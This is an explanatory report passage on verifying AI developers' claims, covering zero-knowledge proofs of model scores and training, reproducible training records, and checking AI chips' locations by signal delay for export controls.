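
The prover links the layers by working backwards from the model's output. At each layer, it reduces a claim about the layer's output to one claim about the layer's weights and another about its input. The verifier checks the claim about the weights against the commitment. The claim about the input becomes the output claim for the previous layer, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is about the test text, which the verifier already has.

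### Proving a test score

*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, uses these tools to certify how well a hidden model does on an auditor's test.

1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule and a range of acceptable scores. The trainer turns the model's architecture and the scoring rule into a fixed set of equations, called a circuit.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test sequences and send them to the trainer.
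4. The trainer runs the model, commits to the intermediate values and proves the score.
5. The auditor checks the proof, and accepts the model if the score falls within the range.

Because the trainer commits before it sees the test, it can't tune the model to the questions. The default score is the loss, which measures how well the model predicts each next token:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(correct next token).

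A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.25 adds 1.39, so a lower loss is better. The auditor can choose other rules, such as measuring fairness by the difference in loss between two groups of texts, or checking safety by the loss on examples of refusals.

The table gives the costs for one sequence of 512 tokens on one NVIDIA A100, a GPU from 2020.

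| Model | Parameters | Commitment | Proof | Check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 175 s | 58.8 s | 0.43 s | 17.0 MiB |
| Llama | 1.1 billion | 138 s | 53.2 s | 0.42 s | 17.3 MiB |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 206 s | 42.4 s | 0.42 s | 19.9 MiB |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 171 s | 41.0 s | 0.41 s | 16.9 MiB |

For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof takes 131 seconds and the check still takes less than half a second. The commitment would take about half an hour at the reported rate, but the trainer can reuse it for every later audit.

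These times cover only the main operations in the model. The researchers timed each operation separately, on made-up data of the right dimensions, and added up the results. They did not time a complete proof for a real model, which would probably take longer. Softmax accounts for 56% to 64% of the proving time for the four models in the table, and the time it takes rises with the square of the sequence length, so long prompts would take much longer to prove. A realistic test also needs many sequences. If an auditor sent 500 prompts of 512 tokens each, the proofs for the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 hours on one GPU, although the trainer could spread the work over several.

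The "PoT" in the name stands for "proof of training", but the scheme proves only an outcome, not how the model was trained. A trainer who had stolen a rival's weights could produce the same proof. Leaving out the training process makes the proof practical to compute, because the amount of computation doesn't depend on how long the training took.

### Earlier systems and proofs of whole replies

Researchers had already produced proofs about single outputs, models' training and small networks. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) introduced ZkAudit, which lets auditors ask questions about a small model and its hidden training data. It can't detect earlier tampering with that data. In the same year, Sun and colleagues reported generating proofs for language models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with each proof smaller than 200 kB. *Towards Verifiable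 AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reported that, for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this system took 388 seconds to generate a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. Qu and colleagues later generated a proof for GPT-2, a much smaller model, in less than 25 seconds without a GPU.

Researchers disagree about how much of the calculation these proofs covered. Sun and colleagues say theirs covers the entire inference process. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) say that Sun's covers only specific components, such as softmax, and that *zkGPT* is a partial implementation for a single token. Several of the *DeepProve* researchers work at Lagrange Labs, which has a competing system, but the disagreement is still a reason not to compare the reported times directly.

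Gailly and colleagues prove complete replies, at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. To save time, they certify that the finished text is correct instead of including the whole generation process in the proof. A 300-token reply from Gemma 3 would still take about three and a half minutes. Their fastest rate, using several machines together, was 1,855 tokens a minute. *NanoZK* (2026) also lets several machines work at once, by giving each layer its own proof, and links the proofs with a chain of hashes.

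Proofs are still far too slow for models the size of today's strongest. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, adapted DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Proving a single matrix product from one layer, for an input of 24 tokens, took 204,138 seconds (more than two days). About 95% of that time was spent on the weight matrix, and Wang's design can reuse that work for later inputs. Each new input would still take about two and a half hours for that one product. The software ran on a CPU, and Wang expects a GPU version to be several orders of magnitude faster.

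Proofs can certify more than a model's performance on a fixed list of questions. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for proving that no small change to a particular input would change a hidden model's classification of it. Testing changes one by one could not establish this, because there are too many of them. The system instead calculates upper and lower limits on what the network can output for any input within a small distance of the original. It searches for good limits outside the proof, which only has to show that they hold. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, the proof took 5 minutes to generate and 10 seconds to verify.

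### Why floating-point numbers are an obstacle

GPUs normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after every step, so the answer can depend on the order of the steps. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 is rounded down both times, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A proof system works with exact equations, so it would need extra equations to describe each rounding.

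Most systems therefore produce proofs about a whole-number version of the model. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenLLM* that this requires more computing and memory and can reduce precision. Wang's whole-number version of DeepSeek-V3 takes up 2.5 terabytes, compared with 680 gigabytes for the original, and represents some very rare values only approximately.

A different approach is to let both sides calculate approximately. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, consider a claim that a calculation *C* on an input *x* gives roughly *y*. They set two limits, Δ₀ and a larger Δ. The verifier must always accept an honest prover if

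|*y* − *C*(*x*)| ≤ Δ₀,

and must almost always reject any prover if

|*y* − *C*(*x*)| > Δ.

Between the two limits, it may do either. The guarantee applies to the exact answer *C*(*x*), whereas earlier systems guarantee only the answer to a rounded calculation.

Every check now has to tolerate a small error, which a cheating prover can exploit. Two different polynomials agree at only a few points in exact arithmetic, but in approximate arithmetic they can be close over a wide range, and the prover can shrink a large error a little in every round until it is small enough to pass. Earlier in 2026, Bitan and colleagues solved this problem for the sumcheck protocol. Das and colleagues extend the solution to calculations with many layers. They choose every random point from a circle on which they can bound the errors, and set the tolerances by working backwards from the input so that a large error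 in the output stays detectable at every step.

This result is theoretical and has not been implemented for language models. It covers calculations made up of additions and multiplications, so softmax would need a further approximation. The precision the proof requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and for a large model it would be far higher than the 16 bits per number that GPUs often use. For now, auditors have to accept proofs about a whole-number copy of the model.

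### What a proof leaves open

*zkLLMPoT* and ZkAudit hide a model's weights but not its architecture (the number of layers, their sizes and how they fit together). This limitation matters little for an open model, but the developers of the strongest models often keep such details secret.

The proof concerns a whole-number copy of the weights, which may behave differently from the original, though Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy for GPT-2 and Gemma 3. *zkLLMPoT* argues that its rounding errors are much smaller than the changes in loss that fine-tuning produces, but its timing tests used made-up numbers, so they did not measure this on a real model. An auditor should test the copy against the original, perhaps inside a TEE that also certifies that the copy was derived from the original.

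The proof also doesn't show that users get the committed model. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) note this limitation of their own auditing framework in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, and suggest adding remote attestation to cover the running service. Qu and colleagues propose a purely cryptographic alternative, in which a regulator would query the service anonymously, like an ordinary user, and later demand proofs of the answers. A provider that had answered with a cheaper model couldn't produce a valid proof that the answer came from the committed one.

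Random checks would also reduce the computation needed, because the provider would have to prove only a small share of its answers. Suppose a regulator demands a proof for one answer in a thousand, chosen at random. A provider that cheats on 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of escaping detection, but one that cheats on 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. This works only if the provider can't predict which answers the regulator will choose and is required to keep the inputs and random choices needed to reproduce each answer.

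### Cost and trust compared with TEEs

| | Attested hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier has to trust | The chipmakers' designs and keys, and the measured program | The difficulty of certain mathematical problems, and the circuit |
| An owner who tampers with the machine | May be able to forge reports | Gains no way to forge a proof |
| Extra time | From about 1% to 39% for serving models in confidential mode, plus hashing | Often a factor of 10,000 or more |
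| Hiding the test from the developer | Possible | Not possible in *zkLLMPoT* |

The factor of 10,000 comes from benchmarks cited by Xue and colleagues. In those benchmarks, proofs for moderate-sized models could also need hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Scaramuzza and colleagues measured a larger gap for a model with 110 parameters. Running it took 4.7 microseconds, and proving the result took about 0.6 seconds.

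TEEs are the better choice today for a company that wants to certify every reply from a large model. Zero-knowledge proofs make the most sense when the verifier distrusts the owner of the machines and needs only a few answers. Two rival states might accept a day of computing for one test score if neither had to trust the other's data centers or an American chipmaker. Scaramuzza and colleagues similarly recommend full proofs for occasional audits, where the auditor may want to check the evidence months later.

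Some researchers are looking for a compromise that takes less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes that the prover commit to all the intermediate values in a calculation and reveal only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check takes about 12. However, the prover must also reveal the weights along the path, so this version doesn't keep the model fully secret. It also replaces the usual cryptographic assumptions with weaker guarantees about whether a verifier can tell different models' internal values apart.

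The doubts about elliptic curves also apply to zero-knowledge proofs. It is unclear whether the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 affect the curve that *zkLLMPoT* uses. If somebody could break that curve, a trainer could commit to one model and switch to another after seeing the test. The weights behind old commitments would still stay secret, because the random term makes every possible row equally likely. Encrypted weights sent to a TEE may lack this protection if an eavesdropper has recorded them. For evidence that has to last many years, Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend STARKs, a family of proofs that should also withstand quantum computers.

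### Mistakes in the circuit

A proof shows only that the prover's hidden numbers satisfy the circuit's equations. If the programmers left out an equation, the prover can satisfy the rest with false numbers. In the earlier division, the proof had to check that 756 = 47 × 16 + 4 and that the remainder was between 0 and 15. Without the second check, a prover could write 756 = 10 × 16 + 596 and continue with 10 in place of 47, and the verifier would still accept the proof.

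Xue and colleagues report that attackers have used missing equations of this kind to forge transactions in working zero-knowledge systems. Proofs take a lot of computation, so developers want to remove equations that seem unnecessary, which makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose a circuit requires that *x* + *y* = 10 and that both numbers lie between 0 and 10. Either range check is redundant, since it follows from the other one and the sum. But if a programmer removes both, a prover can use *x* = 100 and *y* = −90.

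The researchers built a tool that removes a check only if the remaining equations still imply it. On average it removed a quarter of the equations and cut proving time by a third. Their largest circuit had 25.3 million equations, far too many for an auditor to read, so the auditor has to trust the software that generates the circuit, much as it has to trust the inspected program inside a TEE. The auditor can reduce this risk by generating its own circuit from the published architecture. In *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor already recalculates the lookup tables, because a prover who could choose them could change what the model computes.

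If somebody later finds a mistake in the circuit, the auditor can't tell whether the developer exploited it in an earlier proof, because the proof hides the numbers needed to check. But the commitment still fixes the weights, so the auditor can correct the circuit and ask the developer to prove the same score again.

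## Proving how a model was trained

Some legal questions depend on how a model was trained rather than how it behaves. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to the computing used in training, and a copyright dispute may depend on which texts the developer used. A test score can't establish either fact, but a developer can keep a record of the training that somebody else can check.

### The training record

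Training consists of many small steps. In each one, the program takes a batch of examples, works out how to change the weights so that the model predicts those examples a little better, and makes the change. In the simplest method,

*W*ₜ₊₁ = *W*ₜ − η*g*ₜ,

where *W*ₜ is the set of weights after *t* steps, *g*ₜ is the gradient, which the program calculates from *W*ₜ and the batch, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Anyone with the weights, the batch and the settings can repeat the step and compare the result.

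*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) builds a protocol on this idea. The developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. For every step in between, it records which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes the signature. The verifier later loads a checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next checkpoint, and measures the distance between its own weights and the saved ones. The segment passes if the distance is at most a tolerance δ.

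Most training methods keep running averages of past gradients, so a checkpoint has to include those as well as the weights. The verifier also needs the seed, a number that determines the program's random choices, such as how it shuffles the data.

The developer has to commit to the record before it learns which segments the verifier will check. Otherwise it could repair only those segments. *OVIG* (2026) describes a scheme for checking training that a client has paid a provider to do. The provider posts one hash covering every checkpoint before the protocol draws the sample. This hash is the top of a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two below it, so the provider can open one checkpoint and show that it belongs to the committed record without opening the others. A regulator could also ask for a hash at every checkpoint during training, which would stop a developer from inventing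 the whole record afterwards.

The starting weights must be checked separately, because a thief could take somebody else's finished model, train it for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. Jia and colleagues test statistically whether the starting weights look like random draws from the declared distribution. A small image classifier failed this test after an average of seven training steps, when it was still barely better than guessing. A developer that starts from an existing model has to supply the record for that model too.

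### How many segments to check

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

With *f* = 1% and *k* = 300, the chance is about 95%. The table shows how many checks the verifier needs for a 95% chance, and how much of the training it would repeat if the record had 100,000 equal segments.

| Share of segments that are false | Checks needed | Share of training repeated |
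|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0.03% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3% |

For a run at the EU's threshold, 0.3% is 3 × 10²² operations. A hundred GPUs, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would take about nine days to do them.

The number of checks hardly depends on the length of the training, but the computation they require depends on how many segments the developer divides the training into. If the record had only 1,000 segments, 300 checks would repeat 30% of the training. Shorter segments need more checkpoints, though, and one checkpoint of a model with 100 billion parameters takes at least 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. A thousand checkpoints would take 200 terabytes, and 100,000 would take 20 petabytes.

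Jia and colleagues' own protocol checks the largest changes in each pass through the data instead of a random sample, so the formula doesn't apply to it. They reason that honest steps usually make small changes and that a forger's gaps would appear as large ones. But a forger who knows the rule can try to avoid checks by keeping the changes in false segments small, which wouldn't help against random checks.

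Random checks work well against a developer that skipped a tenth of the training or used a different dataset throughout, because many segments would be false, but they work badly against small additions. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can take only a few data points to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If those data points all fall in one of 100,000 segments, checking 300 segments at random has a 0.3% chance of finding it.

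### Why identical training gives different weights

An honest developer and an honest verifier usually get slightly different weights when they train with the same data, settings and seed. Floating-point rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions, and a GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) write in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that the order in which the GPU combines the parts depends on the number and size of its processing units and on how long each thread waits for memory. These differ between types of GPU, so the "deterministic" setting in training software makes results repeatable only on GPUs of the same type.

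Donaghy and colleagues describe further causes. Some chips calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same seed produces different random numbers on chips from different makers. The order of the training data can also change if the developer adds or removes GPUs during the run.

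These differences grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues measured them against the distance between two models trained independently from different random starts. The error was about 0.1% of that distance when they repeated one step at a time, and about 96% when they repeated all 78,000 steps of training a small image classifier. After the full repeat, the copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. A verifier therefore has to check training one segment at a time, with a tolerance larger than the error that arises when an honestly reported segment is repeated, but well below the distance between unrelated models.

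That tolerance turned out to be the protocol's main weakness. Srivastava and colleagues cite several papers showing that a dishonest developer can forge a record whose errors stay within the tolerance. A tighter tolerance would make forgery harder, but the verifier would also reject honest developers whose hardware differs from its own.

In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which also tests each checkpoint for traces of the most recent batches. These traces should appear because models often fit examples they have just seen unusually well for a while. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the method resists several known attacks on proof-of-learning, but note that this temporary effect may not always occur. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, raise a more serious problem for governance. The method often misses undeclared additions, because a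 checkpoint can show all the right traces of the declared data even if the developer also trained on something else.

### Getting exactly the same numbers

Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for a tolerance. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, so small differences between GPUs mostly disappear. But two GPUs can still round to different values. If they were rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 on one would become 2 and 2.5001 on the other would become 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such borderline values, and the auditor rounds them the same way. Copying the direction for every value would create new mismatches. If the trainer rounds 2.0001 down to 2 and the auditor has 1.9999, rounding down would give the auditor 1. For values like these, the trainer logs that the auditor should round normally.

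The researchers trained an image classifier with 23 million parameters and fine-tuned GPT-2 on three types of NVIDIA GPU, and every pair of trainer and auditor got identical weights. In their prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The log for GPT-2 used about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the logged decisions in each step. Large models normally train with 16 bits or fewer, so a method that relies on extra precision would probably slow them down much more.

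If repeating the training reproduces the weights exactly, the two sides can settle a dispute by comparing hashes. The auditor repeats the whole training and compares the top of its Merkle tree with the trainer's. If they differ, the two work down the tree to find the last checkpoint on which they agree. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten comparisons. A judge can then repeat just the next segment to find out who is wrong. Computer scientists call this an optimistic scheme, because everyone assumes the training was honest unless an auditor objects. One honest auditor can catch even a single false step, but must do at least as much computing as the trainer did.

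The rounding log gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom to round borderline values as it likes and choose among the resulting models. Srivastava and colleagues think this is unlikely to produce a model the client would reject, because rounding changes the result less than reshuffling the data does. They leave a full analysis to future work.

A newer approach makes all hardware do the arithmetic in the same order, so no log is necessary. *Verde* (2025) presented a library of such operations for 32-bit numbers and tested it on four NVIDIA GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, the company that developed the library, have since used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. Anyone can repeat any step of its training on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU or an ordinary processor and get the same bits. The library always adds numbers in the same order, never merges a multiplication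 with an addition, and calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position. The order of the training data also doesn't depend on the number of machines.

Repeating all of Open-1B's training on one computer would take too long, so the researchers want many volunteers to check a few steps each. That could eventually catch a single poisoned batch, which random checks would probably miss, but only if honest volunteers cover every step. Gensyn has published the weights, the data and the checkpoints, which a developer can't do if its model must stay secret. The same reproducible arithmetic would still help such a developer, because a verifier at an agreed site could compare hashes without the two sides having to agree on how much numerical difference to allow.

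Liu and Sharma reduce the verifier's work further by having software on the trainer's machine do the checks. After every step, the software adds a signed record to a chain. The record contains short fingerprints of the weights and running averages before and after the step, and hashes of the batch. The software also replays randomly chosen steps to confirm that the declared method gives the recorded results. With this software, training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The verifier receives only the chain and can query it to check, for example, whether particular test questions were in the training data.

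However, the trainer controls the machine that runs the checks. In the fast version, the software hides its signing keys in deliberately obscure code, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't extract the keys or imitate the code. That may be enough for their main use, a public leaderboard for researchers. A regulator shouldn't rely on it against a company with a strong reason to cheat, because the company could spend years reverse-engineering the code. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that uses cryptographic proofs instead of obscure code, but it would be slower.

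### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a verifier check how a model was trained without re-running the training or trusting anything on the developer's machine. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defines such a proof. The developer publishes commitments to a model and a dataset, then proves that running a stated algorithm on the dataset produced the model, without revealing either to the verifier.

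A proof about a model's output covers only the forward pass, in which the model turns an input into a prediction. Each training step also has a backward pass, which calculates the gradient, and an update to the weights. A proof of training has to cover all three and show that each step used a batch from the committed dataset and started from the weights that the previous step produced. The work of proving this grows in proportion to the number of steps.

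Garg and colleagues tested their method on logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with 262,144 records. Training took about one second. Generating the proof took about 70 minutes, not counting a preparatory phase they didn't time. Most of those 70 minutes were spent on checks of the data, which the developer could reuse for other models.

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to neural networks with a system called Kaizen. It generates a proof for each step and combines it with the proof of all earlier steps, so the verifier checks a single 1.36-megabyte proof in about a tenth of a second, however long the training was. The developer still has to prove every step. For VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, and batches of 16 images, this takes about 15 minutes per step according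 to *zkLLMPoT*, and 22 minutes according to Abbaszadeh and colleagues' preprint.

At 15 minutes per step and 16 images per batch, proving one pass through a dataset of 50,000 images takes 3,125 steps and 33 days. Jia and colleagues trained their image classifiers for 200 passes. Proving that many passes at the same rate would take 625,000 steps and nearly 18 years, for a model thousands of times smaller than a large language model.

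Newer systems are much faster. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system by Sun and colleagues that takes less than a second per step for a network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, the same 625,000 steps would take about a week. Liu and Sharma still consider such methods too slow to be practical, and for large models they are probably right, because each step involves far more parameters and data.

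Fine-tuning is easier to prove because a developer can train only a small number of the model's parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step for this kind of update. At the faster rate, 10,000 steps would take about two days. The final proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in a fifth of a second. This could let a developer prove that it applied an agreed safety fine-tuning to a committed model, without proving how it trained the original.

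### Checking the result instead of the process

For some kinds of model, a proof can skip the training process. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) does this for XGBoost, a method that banks use to detect fraud. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Repeating that process inside a proof would take a lot of computation, because the program has to sort the examples into branches without revealing which branch each one goes into.

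ZKBoost starts from the finished trees. The proof shows which leaf each training example reaches in every tree, adds up the statistics from the leaves to the root, and confirms that every split was the best one available. The developer can prove many trees at once, even though it had to train them in order. Dummy branches hide the shape of the trees from the verifier. The system uses a version of XGBoost that avoids floating-point numbers, and its accuracy was within 1% of the standard version's. On random forests, a related type of model, ZKBoost was three to six times as fast as the closest earlier system.

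*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to models whose training is a convex optimisation problem, such as logistic regression. It is possible to measure how far such a model is from the best possible solution. The proof shows that this distance is small, and the computation it requires doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

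Every method that checks the training process can miss a bias introduced through the choice of random seed. The developer normally picks the seed, so it could train with many seeds and keep the model with the bias it wants. Each run would be correct and would pass the check. Tan and colleagues' solution to this problem doesn't work for neural networks, whose training isn't convex. A verifier could instead supply part of the seed after the developer has committed to the data and settings, although the developer could still abandon a run it didn't like.

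### Who sees the data

To repeat a segment, a verifier needs the batches and a checkpoint. A late checkpoint may be nearly as valuable as the finished model. How much data the verifier sees depends on how often the training program used each example. If the verifier repeats a share *s* of each of *E* passes, the share of the dataset it can expect to see is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*E*,

as Jia and colleagues calculate. With *s* = 1% and 200 passes, this is 87%. With a single pass, it is only 1%. For a language model that reads most of its data once or twice, the exposed weights are therefore likely to be the bigger concern. To protect both, the two sides could agree to do the re-run inside a TEE.

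A developer could also run the original training inside a TEE and have the hardware sign a log of it, much as PAL\*M does.

| | Re-running segments | Zero-knowledge proof | Log signed by a TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the data and weights besides the developer | The verifier, for the segments it checks | Nobody | Nobody, unless the TEE fails |
| Steps covered | A sample, or all of them at full cost | All | All |
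| Extra computing | 0.3% of the training in the example above | Under a second to 22 minutes per step for networks of about 10 million parameters | 6% for GPT-2 in PAL\*M, plus the slowdown from confidential mode |
| What the verifier relies on | Repeatable arithmetic and an early commitment | Cryptography and a correct circuit | The chipmakers, their keys and the measured program |

### Training that the record leaves out

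A developer could record a training run on agreed data but also train the model for a few days on something else without recording it. Extra training after the last recorded step would change the weights, so their hash would no longer match the record. A verifier can detect this if it also has evidence of which weights are in service. Extra training before the first step would show up in the test of the starting weights. Extra training in the middle would break the link between one step and the next. A proof or a TEE log would always reveal that break, but a random sample of segments could miss it.

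All three methods can therefore show, with different degrees of confidence, that a particular model had no other training, but not that the developer trained no other model. This can matter even for the declared model, because an undeclared model might have written the declared model's training data. The record would list that text like any other, but would not count the computing used to produce it.

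To find undeclared runs, a verifier needs evidence from the chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. An inspector could later ask the owner for a training record that explains each snapshot, and an owner that had left out a run would have no honest record to show. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues consider chips that report the amount of computing, the data and the techniques used in a training run. The possible components they list include secure meters and monotonic counters, which can only count upwards. If each signed report included the next number from such a counter, a missing number would show that the owner had withheld a report. Both ideas would need changes to chips or their firmware, and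 neither covers a chip that the inspector doesn't know about.

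## Checking a chip's location by signal delay

The US restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries. Smugglers often import chips legally into a third country, such as Malaysia, then relabel them and ship them on, as the researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A regulator would therefore like to check that a chip sold to a buyer in Malaysia is still there. Two states with an AI agreement might also each want to check that the other's declared chips are in its declared data centres.

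In 2024, Brass and Aarne compared several ways to check a chip's location in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They found that the most promising method was to time a chip's replies to landmark servers at known locations.

### From reply time to distance

Suppose a landmark sends a message to a chip at distance *d* and gets a reply after time *t*. The signal covers the distance twice at speed *v*, and the network and the chip add a further delay *w*. Then

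*t* = 2*d*/*v* + *w*, so *d* = (*t* − *w*)*v*/2 ≤ *tv*/2.

The value of *w* is unknown, but it can't be negative, so ignoring it still gives an upper limit on the distance. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200,000 kilometres per second. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark.

| Reply time | Limit at the speed of light in fibre | Limit at the speed of light in a vacuum |
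|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | 7,500 km |
| 200 ms | Anywhere on Earth | Anywhere on Earth |

IAPS applies the fibre formula to a landmark in Osaka. A data centre in Tokyo replies in about 9.3 milliseconds, which shows that the chip is within 933 kilometres of Osaka. It can't be in Shanghai, which is about 1,360 kilometres away. A data centre in Shanghai replies in about 48.5 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 kilometres. Japan and most of China are within that distance, so the reply doesn't prove that the chip is in China. But a chip in Tokyo could have replied much faster, so a regulator has a reason to investigate.

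The circle for the Tokyo chip is more than twice as large as it needs to be, because Tokyo is only about 400 kilometres from Osaka. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In one of IAPS's examples, data travelled 11,050 kilometres by way of Stockholm and Munich to get from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 kilometres apart. Replies between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, which is too slow to rule out anywhere on Earth. They took slightly longer than replies between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

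Congestion can only add delay, so a landmark can send several messages and use the fastest reply. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an implementation outline with the same title as Brass and Aarne's report, suggests about 20 messages. The chip also needs time to sign its reply. PAL\*M's signed reports took about a second to produce, which would add 100,000 kilometres to the circle's radius, so a practical scheme has to time something much shorter. In O'Gara and colleagues' protocol, the chip sets up an encrypted connection with the landmark before signing a challenge, so the landmark can leave the setup out of the timing. Each millisecond of signing still adds 100 kilometres.

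The fibre formula assumes that the owner has no faster connection. Radio and laser links carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, so a chip 1,500 kilometres away could in principle reply in 10 milliseconds and seem to be within 1,000 kilometres. Switching between fibre and radio at each end would use up some of the time saved. A verifier could rule this out by using the vacuum speed, but the radius of every circle would then be 50% larger. After trying this with real network timings, IAPS estimated that chips whose owners had reported their location truthfully might fail the check more than half the time.

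### Combining several landmarks

One circle usually covers too large an area to be useful. With several landmarks, the chip must be inside all the circles at once. If landmark *i* is at position *L*ᵢ and gets a reply after time *t*ᵢ, the chip's position *x* must satisfy

|*x* − *L*ᵢ| ≤ *vt*ᵢ/2 for every *i*.

Suppose two landmarks are 1,000 kilometres apart, one due west of the other. The western one gets a reply from the chip in 6 milliseconds and the eastern one in 5, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the first and 500 of the second. The circles with those radii overlap in a strip about 100 kilometres wide and 460 kilometres long. If a third landmark, 500 kilometres north of the middle of the strip, gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip must be in the northernmost 130 kilometres or so of the strip.

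If the circles don't all overlap, at least one measurement is wrong. Somebody may have sent a signal faster than the assumed speed, or a landmark may not be at its recorded location. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), from GeoComply, a company that sells location technology, suggests guarding against the second problem by having landmarks time signals between each other.

### What an owner can fake

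An owner can enlarge the circles by delaying a reply or sending it by a longer route, but the chip's true position always stays inside them. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the landmark. If the reply is slow, the chip may be near or far, because a busy network or deliberate delay by the owner can also slow a reply.

For this reason, the rules have to make the owner responsible for getting a fast reply. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if the measurements can't rule out a restricted country, regulators could assume that the chip is there. In practice this means a deadline. If the nearest restricted place is at distance *D* from the landmark, the reply has to arrive in less than

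2*D*/*v*.

Qingdao in China is about 600 kilometres from Seoul, so a chip in South Korea would have to answer a landmark in Seoul within 6 milliseconds to show that it isn't in Qingdao. The Russian city of Kaliningrad is only about 100 kilometres from Gdańsk in Poland, so the deadline for a landmark in Gdańsk would have to be 1 millisecond. A chip in Kaliningrad couldn't meet that deadline over fibre, but a chip in Gdańsk with a slow connection might miss it too.

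Honest owners could also add delay to protect their privacy. A chip 50 kilometres from the Seoul landmark could reply in half a millisecond. If it waited another 4 milliseconds, the reply would show only that the chip was within 450 kilometres, which is still enough to rule out Qingdao. The landmark would still receive the chip's internet address.

Systems that calculate a single most likely position instead of a strict limit are easier to fool. An owner can shift the estimate by adding different delays for different landmarks. IAPS cites a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which attackers could move the estimated position by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

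Real connections are slower than the theoretical limit, so landmarks can measure how long messages take between known places and use those times to draw smaller circles. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends setting the maximum distance for each delay with a curve that would have been right for about 95% of the measured pairs. This makes the location more precise, but physics no longer guarantees the limit, and a chip with an unusually good connection may be farther away than the curve allows.

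An owner can get such a connection by renting dark fibre, which is unused optical cable that avoids the detours and congestion of the public internet. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdańsk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which a government or a large smuggling operation could afford. This attack works against calibrated circles but not against the basic formula, because light travels no faster in dark fibre than in other fibre. GeoComply says the laws of physics prevent an owner from faking a shorter distance to a server, which is true if the verifier uses the vacuum speed but not if it uses a calibrated curve.

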